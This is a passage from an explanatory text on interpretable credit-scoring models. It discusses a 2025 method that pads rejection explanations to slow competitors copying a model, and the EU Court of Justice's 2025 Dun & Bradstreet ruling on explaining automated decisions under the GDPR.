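Companies also worry that competitors will copy their models. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) offers a way to explain individual decisions without revealing the whole model. It calls a model transparent if outsiders can work out the model, which differs from Lipton's use of the word. A competitor can send a lender many invented applications, collect the answers and train a copy on them. Explanations make this easier, because a single rule such as "we reject everyone with an income below $5,000" reveals the answer for every applicant with an income that low.

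Their method applies to models that consist of rules, and they show how to convert additive models with stepped curves into this form. It adds true but unnecessary conditions to the explanation. A 19-year-old with a low income would learn that the lender rejects people who earn less than $5,000 and are aged 20 or under. This is true of the model, and it reveals much less. If 200 of 1,000 past applicants had such a low income but only 15 of those were 20 or younger, a competitor learns the answer for 15 of them instead of 200. The method looks for the explanation $e$ that solves

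$$\min_{e \supseteq r} \text{supp}(e) \quad \text{with } |e| \le l$$

where $r$ is the set of conditions in the rule that led to the rejection, $\text{supp}(e)$ is the number of past applicants who meet all the conditions in $e$, and $l$ is the greatest number of conditions allowed.

The method effectively protected models in tests against three ways of copying them. Zhong and colleagues say a persistent competitor will eventually succeed anyway, so the aim is to slow the copying.

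They call these explanations completely faithful, which is true by their definition because every applicant who meets the stated conditions gets the same decision. But the 19-year-old may well conclude that age mattered, wait two years to reapply, and then be rejected for the same low income. The lender would tell applicants that there may be other reasons for a rejection, but not that one of the stated conditions made no difference.

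Trade secrets and gaming are therefore objections to publishing a model. The lender's own staff can still read every rule, and so can a regulator who promises confidentiality. Neither objection justifies using a model that the lender's staff can't understand.

### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what people can demand from a company that keeps its model secret. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's credit was not good enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

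On 27 February 2025, the Court ruled (case C-203/22) that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be sufficient.

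Under the judgment, a company also can't refuse to explain a decision simply by calling the information a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that excludes the customer's right whenever a trade secret is at stake.

For the person affected, then, complete disclosure is neither necessary nor sufficient. Erasmus and colleagues count a full list of calculations as an explanation and the Court does not, but both agree that such a list may leave people without any understanding.

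The judgment doesn't require companies to use interpretable models. A company with a black box could offer a counterfactual explanation by running the model again with a different income. An additive model makes this easier because the company can read the effect of a different income from a single curve. The requirement to explain what the company "actually applied" seems to rule out a plausible but invented account. The lender's padded explanation would also be hard to defend, because it suggests that a different age might have changed the decision.
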